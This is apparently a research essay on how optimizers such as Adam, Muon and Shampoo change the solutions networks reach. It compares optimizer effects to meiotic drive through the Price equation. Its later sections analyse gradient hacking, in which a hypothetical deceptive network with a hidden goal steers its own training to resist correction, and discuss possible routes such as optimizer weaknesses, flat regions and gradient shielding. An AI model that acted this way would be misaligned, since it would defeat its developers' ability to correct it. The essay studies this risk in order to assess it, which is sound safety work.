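In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (2025), Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues argue that researchers judge optimizers too much by speed. A neural network's loss has many low points, and the path the optimizer takes determines which one training reaches. The optimizer would affect only the speed of training if the loss were bowl-shaped, with one lowest point. They propose designing optimizers to produce particular kinds of solution, even if training takes longer.

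In one demonstration of forgetting, they trained a small network on pairs of digits in turn, discarding each pair's data before moving on to the next. With Adam, the network ended up accurate only on the last pair, and lowering the learning rate didn't help. With Shampoo, it kept some accuracy on earlier pairs. In a related test with three tasks, where all optimizers started from the same weights, Shampoo produced internal activations that occupied fewer dimensions.

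This last result is hard to generalise. Wang and colleagues found that Muon, which takes the same step as Shampoo when neither uses past gradients, produced weight matrices whose strength was spread over more directions than with Adam. They measured weights in a language model, whereas the earlier result came from activations in a tiny network trained on successive tasks. Both results may be right, but they don't justify a general claim that Muon and Shampoo use more directions, or that they use fewer.

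Pascanu and colleagues' other example is a preconditioner that multiplies each parameter's gradient by |θ|^β, where β is positive. With β = 1, a weight of 1 moves ten times as far as a weight of 0.1 with the same gradient. Small weights therefore barely move, which produces networks with many weights close to zero. A weight at exactly zero never moves, even if its gradient is nonzero and moving it would lower the loss, so the rule fails the test for rescaling at that point.

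Here the update rule favours components that are already large, but they still can't grow against the gradient, because every weight that changes moves in the direction that lowers the loss to first order. The effect also doesn't require a special optimizer. For small steps, plain gradient descent gives the same result if the network stores a number φ for each weight and computes the weight as a power of φ, as in the earlier method Powerpropagation.

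A difference between two finished networks is therefore not evidence that a component gained in a way that raised the network's loss. In both examples with a and b, the two methods produced different strengths even though every step in every parameter lowered the loss. Testing for independent gain requires the component's slopes while it was growing, which a comparison of final weights doesn't include.

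If one network in such a comparison has a much higher loss, its features may also differ simply because it has learned less. In the comparison by Orvieto and Gower, gradient descent was still far behind Adam after the same amount of training, so a feature missing from its network might have appeared later. Vasudeva and colleagues reduced this problem in some of their tests by matching the training loss. Researchers also need several random starting points for each optimizer, because even two runs with the same optimizer can produce different neurons.

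### Movement outside the span of the inputs

Some differences come from Adam's dependence on coordinates. Gradient descent changes a neuron's weights only within the span of its inputs, while Adam can move them outside it. Adding momentum to gradient descent doesn't change this, since an average of past gradients stays in the same span. Under gradient descent, any part of the initial weights outside the span stays the same, or shrinks if there is weight decay.

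Zhang and colleagues, who proposed direction-preserving Adam in 2017, suggest that staying in the span is useful if real data lie close to a surface with far fewer dimensions than the input. They report that their method did as well as gradient descent on new images, while ordinary Adam did worse. Vasudeva and colleagues found that Adam did better on several image datasets, but their tests used data with misleading features. Which optimizer generalises better may therefore depend on how the new data differ from the training data.

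Movement outside the span can affect the solution for a very long time. For example, suppose a classifier has two weights and one training example, with input (2, 1) and label "yes". Its score is 2w₁ + w₂, and its loss is log(1 + e^(−score)), which falls as the score rises but never reaches zero. As in the earlier example with this input, gradient descent from zero moves the weights along (2, 1), while sign descent moves them along (1, 1), partly in a direction where the training loss is flat.

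With a positive ε, Adam eventually stops acting like sign descent. As the score rises, the gradients shrink until they are smaller than ε, after which Adam's step is nearly proportional to the gradient. Fan and Szepesvári (2026), in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, calculate how long this shift takes to change the classifier. They assume full-batch training without weight decay on data that a linear rule can classify perfectly.

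The classifier's margin is its lowest score on any training example (counting scores for the wrong class as negative), divided by the size of the weights. In the example, the direction with the largest margin is (1, 1) if size means the largest single weight, and (2, 1) if it means Euclidean length. Earlier work had shown that Adam approaches the first kind of solution when ε is zero and the second when ε is positive. Fan and Szepesvári show that with a small positive ε, Adam initially comes close to the first kind and gets close to the second only much later.

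| Learning rate at step t | Steps until updates follow the gradient | Steps until the Euclidean margin improves by a set amount |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional to 1/√t | Proportional to log²(1/ε) | A power of 1/ε |
| Proportional to 1/t | A power of 1/ε | Exponential in a power of 1/ε |

The delay arises because the weights are already large and growing very slowly when the updates change. In the example with one input, with ε = 10⁻⁸ and a constant learning rate of 0.001, the gradients become about as small as ε after roughly 6,000 steps, when both weights are near 6. The ratio w₂/w₁ should then fall from 1 towards ½, but reaching even ⅔ takes about 4 × 10¹⁵ more steps. No training run is nearly that long, so in practice the classifier keeps the direction that sign descent gave it.

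The direction therefore lasts much longer than Adam's memory of past gradients, which fades within thousands of steps even with β₂ = 0.999. But it persists because the training data don't penalise it, so it isn't an independent gain, which requires growth or persistence against the gradient. Fan and Szepesvári add that the later change of direction can improve or worsen performance on new data, long after the classifier has stopped making errors on its training data.

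### Outlier activations

Transformers test the dependence on coordinates at a larger scale. Their layers pass information through the residual stream, a list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. Rotating this list and adjusting the weight matrices to match would leave the network's function unchanged, apart from some details of normalization. Gradient descent would also follow the same path in rotated form, so it should not favor any particular coordinate. Yet in many trained language models, a few coordinates have much larger activations than the rest.

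In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (2023), Nelson Elhage, Robert Lasenby and Christopher Olah of Anthropic investigated why a few coordinates of the residual stream take extreme values. They measured these outliers with kurtosis, which is 3 for normally distributed values and much higher when a few values are extreme. They ruled out layer normalization and the limited precision of computer arithmetic, and tentatively attributed the outliers to Adam's separate scaling of each parameter. When they put fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers, so that Adam's coordinates no longer matched those of the stream, the outliers disappeared and the network still trained properly.

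Later work supports this explanation. In 2024 Prannay Kaul and colleagues built OrthoAdam, which rotates the gradients, applies Adam and rotates the update back. Together with a change to the attention formula, it lowered the kurtosis of the activations from 1,657 to 3.1. Bobby He and colleagues found that year that optimizers with non-diagonal preconditioners also greatly reduce outliers. In 2025 Jungwoo Park and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens using Muon and two changes to the architecture. Its excess kurtosis, which is zero for a normal distribution, was 0.04, compared with more than 1,800 in standard models. Because Kaul's and Park's groups changed the network as well as the optimizer, their figures don't isolate Adam's share of the effect.

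The rotation argument explains how Adam can treat coordinates as special, but not why activity in a few of them grows so large. A single sign step changes every weight by the same amount, which would spread activity across coordinates. The growth must therefore depend on how the combined effect of many steps interacts with the rest of the network.

Engineers often store a trained network's numbers with only a few bits each to save memory, and one huge outlier forces them to round all the other numbers coarsely. Ordinary training doesn't include this rounding in the loss, so rounding error contributes nothing to the gradient that would shrink outliers. None of these experiments measured whether the loss opposed the outliers' growth.

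## Arguments from evolutionary theory and gradient hacking

The comparisons of trained networks do not show whether any component grew against the shared loss gradient. Biologists can answer the corresponding question about a gene more directly, because they can count its copies and separately measure its effect on the animals that carry it. Evolutionary theory also describes what a harmful gene needs to spread, which gives us something specific to look for in an optimizer.

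### A gene that spreads while harming its carriers

Most animals have two copies of each gene, one from each parent, and pass one at random to each offspring. Carriers of a rare gene usually have a single copy, so about half of their offspring inherit it. In a population of constant size, each animal has two offspring on average, so the number of copies of the gene is multiplied by 2 × 0.5 = 1 each generation. If the gene reduces its carriers' fitness (their expected number of offspring) by 30 percent, the number of copies is multiplied by 2 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.7 each generation, and the gene soon disappears.

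Some genes reach more than half of a carrier's offspring, which biologists call meiotic drive. They have found such genes in mice and fruit flies, among other species. Suppose 90 percent of a carrier's offspring inherit a rare driving gene that also costs 30 percent of fitness. The gene then multiplies by

2 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 1.26

per generation. Starting from one copy in 10,000, it reaches one in 100 after about 20 generations. With this much drive, a rare gene spreads as long as it costs its carriers less than 44 percent of their fitness. If animals with two copies also lose 30 percent, the gene eventually replaces its alternative completely, and every animal in the population is 30 percent less fit than before.

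This can happen because the number of copies of the gene can rise while its carriers do worse. The gene itself causes the bias in transmission, so every new copy carries the bias and the effect doesn't fade.

### The Price equation

The Price equation, which George Price developed in the early 1970s, separates the two effects. Let θ be the value of a trait in one individual, and let w be that individual's fitness relative to the average. From one generation to the next, the average trait changes by

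Δθ̄ = Cov(w, θ) + E(wΔθ)

The covariance term represents selection and is positive if fitter individuals tend to have higher values of the trait. The other term is the average difference in the trait between offspring and parent, weighted by each parent's number of offspring. It includes the effect of biased transmission.

Let θ be the fraction of an animal's two copies of the gene that are the driving version, which is one half for a typical carrier. Selection alone would reduce the driving version's frequency by 30 percent per generation. Carriers pass it on at a rate of 0.9 instead of 0.5, which adds 0.7 × 0.4/0.5, or 56 percent. Together, these effects raise the frequency by 26 percent, as before.

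The evolutionary biologist Steven Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, rewrites the equation in a form that also covers optimizers:

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

The force f is the slope of performance with respect to each parameter. The metric M is a matrix that rescales the force, b is a bias, and ξ is noise that averages to zero. Frank defines f for maximising performance, so for a network that minimises a loss, f is the negative loss gradient.

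Frank derives the first term by fitting a straight line to fitness as a function of the trait. The covariance of fitness and trait then equals the slope of that line times the variance of the trait. With several traits, the covariance becomes the covariance matrix of the traits times the list of slopes, which biologists call the Lande equation. As the population narrows to a single point, the fitted slopes become ordinary gradients. Other matrices can then replace the covariance matrix, so the same formula describes updates to a single network.

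The bias has two parts, b = Cβ + γ. The vector γ is the average change that transmission would cause if it were unrelated to performance, and Cβ corrects for any association between transmission and performance. In the example, γ would raise the driving gene's frequency by 80 percent, and Cβ reduces that increase by 24 percentage points because the carriers have fewer offspring.

### Preconditioners and correlated responses

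A preconditioner plays the same part in an optimizer as the covariance of traits does in a population. Suppose a species of bird would do better with deeper beaks and slightly better with shorter ones, but birds with deep beaks also tend to have long ones. Give both traits a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.8, and let the slopes of fitness be 0.5 for depth and −0.1 for length. The Lande equation gives

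change in depth = 1 × 0.5 + 0.8 × (−0.1) = 0.42

change in length = 0.8 × 0.5 + 1 × (−0.1) = 0.30

Suppose selection favours shorter, deeper beaks, but length and depth are correlated. Beaks can then get longer as they get deeper. In one such case, the extra length lowers fitness by 0.03 and the extra depth raises it by 0.21, so fitness rises overall. The same algebra applies to a preconditioner that mixes parameters, which can move a single parameter uphill on the loss. Frank writes the total fitness gain as fᵀMf, the same expression that guarantees a falling loss for every positive definite preconditioner.

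A correlated response doesn't last the way drive does. Once beaks are deep enough, selection on depth stops, and the remaining selection against length makes beaks shorter again. As with any positive definite preconditioner, change stops only where neither trait is under selection. A driving gene, by contrast, can keep spreading even though selection opposes it at every step, because its gain comes from the bias term.

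The exception is a direction with no variation, where selection can't change a harmful trait, however strong the selection is. Similarly, the preconditioner that Pascanu and colleagues describe can't move a weight that is exactly zero. But such a trait or weight stays fixed rather than growing.

### Momentum as bias

Frank places momentum in the bias term, which also holds biased transmission, so momentum might seem to be the optimizer's counterpart of meiotic drive. The table shows how Frank classifies three rules. It keeps the notation used so far, and m is an average of the slopes of performance.

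| Rule | Metric M | Performance-related bias Cβ | Other bias γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent with weight decay | η | 0 | −ηλθ |
| Polyak's momentum | η(1 − β₁) | 0 | ηβ₁ × previous m |
| Adam | η/(√v + ε) | M × β₁/(1 − β₁) × previous m | 0 |

Frank puts Polyak's momentum in the bias term, γ, where most of the driving gene's advantage also appears, but puts Adam's momentum in Cβ. Both rules use the same average of past gradients. If v stayed constant and equal for all parameters, Adam would take the same steps as Polyak's method apart from a constant factor, but their momentum would still be in different terms. The classification therefore reflects how Frank wrote out each rule, not a difference in what momentum does. Frank describes the decomposition as a notational partition of change, so being in the bias term doesn't by itself show that something behaves like drive.

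The more important difference is where the bias comes from. A driving gene gets into 90 percent of offspring however much it harms its carriers. Momentum consists of past gradients of the shared loss, so a gene with momentum would have a transmission bias equal to a decaying average of its own past effects on fitness. If the gene had always been harmful, the bias would work against it. If it had long been helpful and then became equally harmful, it would keep spreading for about six generations with β₁ = 0.9 and then decline.

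By the earlier calculation for single parameters, heavy-ball momentum with exact gradients can't make any component's first-order contributions add up to a rise in the loss over a whole run, a limit that doesn't apply to the driving gene.

Weight decay is closer to drive in that it never fades and doesn't depend on the loss. It can hold a weight in place when the loss alone would make it larger. But it pulls weights towards zero, so it could make a component grow only indirectly, by shrinking weights that suppress the component. Under plain gradient descent, though, all the parameters still follow the gradient of one shared penalised loss.

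### Competition between copies

We can also describe meiotic drive as selection at a lower level. Frank expands the Price equation by dividing a population into groups and applying the equation again inside each group. If we treat each carrier as a group of two genes, the driving gene outcompetes its alternative 90 to 10. Selection between animals then disfavors the gene, while selection inside each animal favors it.

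Ordinary training has no lower level at which rival versions of a component compete for the same place, because there is one network, with one value for each parameter. Two circuits may compete to fit the same data, but the gradient of the shared loss determines how much each one grows.

Frank describes algorithms that train several networks at once and occasionally replace a weak one with a clone of a strong one. A harmful component could then spread because the rest of its network performs well, much as a harmful gene can spread if it sits next to a very useful one. This differs from drive because the copying depends on the performance of the whole network, which the component lowers. The copying is also unrelated to momentum or Adam.

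### Gradient hacking

A driving gene spreads without foresight, but AI safety researchers have also considered networks that might have foresight. Gradient hacking is a hypothetical behaviour in which a network deliberately influences its own training updates. Evan Hubinger described it in *Gradient hacking* (2019). He was concerned with a network that has learned a goal different from its training objective and hides the difference. Such a network would have a reason to prevent training from changing its goal.

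A network could influence its own gradients without access to the training program, because those gradients depend on how it computes its outputs. Hubinger's example was a network that performs very badly whenever its goal changes. He argued that gradient descent would then leave the goal unchanged, since any change to it would raise the loss.

According to *Extremely naive gradient hacking doesn't work*, Hubinger no longer endorses this example. *Thoughts on gradient hacking* explains what is wrong with it. If performance collapses only past a sharp threshold, the gradient doesn't reflect the collapse beforehand, so gradient descent keeps changing the goal until it crosses the threshold. If performance declines gradually instead, the network keeps performing worse than it could, and the gradient acts on whatever causes the decline. Momentum wouldn't protect the goal at a sharp threshold,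 since it would tend to carry the parameters further across.

*Towards Deconfusing Gradient Hacking* makes the more general point that the loss is a fixed function of all the parameters, so a network can't reshape it and can only occupy one point or another on it. One component can change how the loss depends on the other parameters, but training updates that component's parameters at the same time.

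Gradient hacking and independent gain overlap only partly. Independent gain doesn't require a network with goals or knowledge of its training. And if a network protected a harmful component under plain gradient descent, that wouldn't count as independent gain, because momentum or Adam wouldn't be the cause.

### Why gradient hacking may be extremely difficult

The AI safety company Conjecture argues that gradient hacking is almost impossible under an ideal form of gradient descent, provided the network trains on a fixed distribution of data that it can't influence. If a component makes the output worse, the same gradient step weakens the component and its connections to the rest of the network, and makes the rest less sensitive to it.

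Conjecture's *Gradient hacking is extremely difficult* (2023) lists five properties that a gradient hacker would have to overcome. That essay doesn't mention momentum or Adam, and neither do the posts by Hubinger and others that this account mainly draws on. The right-hand column below applies the earlier analyses of these optimizers to Conjecture's list.

| Property of ideal gradient descent | Under momentum, Adam or Muon |
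|---|---|
| Each parameter responds to its own slope, at the same time as all the others | Muon mixes slopes within a weight matrix |
| Each step goes in the steepest direction | True only for other measures of step size, and only without memory |
| No memory of earlier steps | Momentum and Adam's running averages are memories |
| Only first derivatives matter | Past gradients also carry some information about curvature |
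| Only the effects of tiny changes matter | Still true of each gradient, including the stored ones |

The loss of the no-memory property seems the most important. Conjecture argues that without memory, the harm a component does now can't be offset by a reduction in loss that it will cause later or has caused in the past. Momentum does let past reductions offset present harm to a limited extent, but in the earlier example of a slope that reverses, this moves a weight uphill by only 0.0024 at a learning rate of 0.001. Neither momentum nor Adam takes future reductions into account.

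Conjecture also argues that optimizers are easier to exploit if they merely find some direction that lowers the loss. Its examples include genetic algorithms, which accept or reject a whole set of changes together, so a harmful change can survive alongside a useful one. Muon also moves some weights in directions that would raise the loss on their own, while the total loss falls. But each harmful weight still has a gradient that opposes it, and Muon uses that gradient in every later update. A genetic algorithm has no such information about the separate parts of a change it has accepted.

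### Exceptions in practical training

Conjecture lists gradient clipping among the ways real training falls short of the ideal. Clipping limits the size of updates, so a component with very large weights could take a long time to remove. Adam's limit on step size has a similar effect. With a steady gradient and a learning rate of 0.0003, Adam needs about 3,300 steps to bring a weight of 1 to zero and about 330,000 for a weight of 100. However, the weight would take roughly as long to grow to 100, and the gradient would have to favour that growth.

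Regions where the loss is almost flat are another exception. Conjecture notes that a harmful component could survive there for a whole training run, but that better preconditioners would reduce the problem. Adam, for example, enlarges steps where gradients are small.

Adam can make a component less stable even without any pressure from the loss. In a comment quoted in *Thoughts on gradient hacking*, Hubinger says he is most concerned about a deceptive network with almost perfect loss. The loss would then put little pressure against the network's goal, and the network would mainly have to resist random drift. *Thoughts on gradient hacking* replies that networks trained on complex tasks are unlikely to have almost perfect loss.

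Adam makes the drift much larger. Suppose a weight receives only independent noise of size 10⁻⁵, and the learning rate is 0.001. Over 10,000 steps, plain gradient descent typically moves the weight by about 10⁻⁶. Adam rescales the noise, so it typically moves the weight by about 0.1, or 100,000 times as far. A component that depends on finely tuned weights would therefore be harder to preserve under Adam, unless changing those weights raised the loss enough for the gradient to push them back.

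*Towards Deconfusing Gradient Hacking* identifies three possible routes:

- The network could settle at a minimum of the loss that happens to preserve the harmful component. Some local minima may be poor, and even a perfect one may allow bad behaviour on inputs absent from the training data.
- It could exploit a weakness in the optimizer that keeps it away from every minimum.
- In reinforcement learning, it could affect its future training data and so change the loss itself.

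At a minimum of the loss, no gradient opposes the component, so its persistence isn't independent gain. A network could also change its own training data under plain gradient descent. For Adam, the most important route is the weakness in the optimizer, because Adam can settle where the shared gradient isn't zero. The post also points out that developers often stop training large models before convergence, so a component may survive because training ended before removing it.

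### Gradient noise and slower removal

The best argument that Adam could favour a component starts with Adam's division of each step by √v, which, as Frank notes, shortens steps in directions with a large slope or a lot of noise. A component's behaviour affects the noise in its gradient, so that behaviour can also affect how quickly Adam changes the component. In this respect the component resembles a gene that influences its own transmission.

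The effect can be large. Suppose two harmful weights both have an average slope of 0.01 and must move by 0.5 to become harmless. The standard deviation of the gradient is 0.01 for one weight and 1 for the other. If v is steady, ε is negligible and the learning rate is 0.001, the results are:

| Standard deviation of the gradient | Average Adam step | Steps needed under Adam | Steps needed under gradient descent |
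|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.71 η | about 700 | 50,000 |
| 1 | 0.01 η | about 50,000 | 50,000 |

Under Adam, the noisy weight lasts about 70 times as long as the quiet one, but Adam still moves it in the right direction. In the Price equation, this corresponds to multiplying the selection term by a smaller positive number, whereas drive adds a separate term with the opposite sign. A harmful gene that declined by 0.4 percent per generation instead of 30 percent would last much longer but wouldn't spread.

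Noise also slows the growth of useful components, so a noisy component has no general advantage. It could still gain one if it grew while it was useful and its gradients had little noise, then became harmful and noisy at the same time, because Adam would remove it slowly. If the noise had been there from the start, Adam would have built the component just as slowly, given a slope of the same size.

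Large minibatches reduce this protection. Suppose a component affects the loss only when it does harm, and always with the same slope. With minibatches of 3,000 independent sequences, the average Adam step is about 0.98η if the harm occurs in one sequence out of 100, and still about 0.3η if it occurs in one out of 30,000. Under plain gradient descent, the average step is proportional to how often the harm occurs, so a component that rarely does harm gets more protection than under Adam.

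### Skewed gradients and growth against the average

Adam's underweighting of large gradients is a more serious possibility, because it can reverse the direction of movement. Consider a component whose strength is a single parameter a. In 99 percent of examples, making the component stronger helps slightly, with a slope of −1. In the remaining 1 percent it does great harm, with a slope of +100. The average slope is

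0.99 × (−1) + 0.01 × 100 = +0.01

so a stronger component raises the shared loss, and plain gradient descent would weaken it on average. Adam with one example per minibatch and β₂ = 0.95 strengthens it instead, as in Reddi's counterexample. This growth goes against the shared gradient, the update rule causes it, and it continues for as long as the slopes stay the same. It therefore meets the definition of independent gain, though only in an artificial problem with one parameter.

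The advantage depends on how the component's effects are spread over the data. If we reverse all the signs, the component does slight harm in 99 percent of examples and helps greatly in the rest. Strengthening the component would then lower the shared loss, but Adam weakens it. Adam in effect gives too much weight to how often a component helps and too little to how much it helps. Adam can therefore favour a harmful component or work against a useful one.

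Meiotic drive is more systematic than Adam's effect. A gene variant with stronger drive leaves more copies than one with weaker drive, other things being equal, so the drive itself can spread. Adam has no comparable process that makes a component's gradients more skewed over time. At most, it acts as a filter that, in a network with many components, could leave more of those that often help a little but on rare occasions do great harm than plain gradient descent would.

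The filter gets weaker with larger minibatches. In the example, the approximation based on the average of g³ predicts that Adam switches from strengthening the component to weakening it, as gradient descent does, at around 200 to 300 independent examples per minibatch. Language model minibatches contain thousands of sequences, so the harm would have to be far rarer than one sequence in 100 for Adam to strengthen such a component. Harm that rare would also have to be extremely severe to outweigh the frequent small benefits.

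### Attempts to build an example

No experiment described so far shows lasting independent gain in a trained network. Researchers have tried to build gradient hackers by hand, with little success. Conjecture's essay draws on failed attempts to construct simple ones. *Towards Deconfusing Gradient Hacking* describes a similar problem, in which the part of the network meant to steer the rest kept changing during training. Members of EleutherAI, an open research group, discussed how to construct an example in a real model, but the group's *Obstacles to Gradient Hacking* reports that they found neither a good example nor a proof that none exists.

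These failures are weak evidence that gradient hacking is impossible, because the attempts were informal and a capable network might find a method that people missed. They are even weaker evidence against independent gain through Adam, which wouldn't require a network to plan anything.

In a small experiment described under Hubinger's post, a commenter tested whether a network could keep a flaw that training should remove. The commenter trained the network to misclassify one handwritten digit while keeping at zero the gradients that would correct the error. Further training on correctly labelled digits still removed the flaw, though the commenter hadn't tried very hard to preserve it. Another comment cites a 2022 paper with a construction that apparently shields part of a network from gradients. But such a shield would also work under plain gradient descent, so it wouldn't be evidence of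 independent gain.
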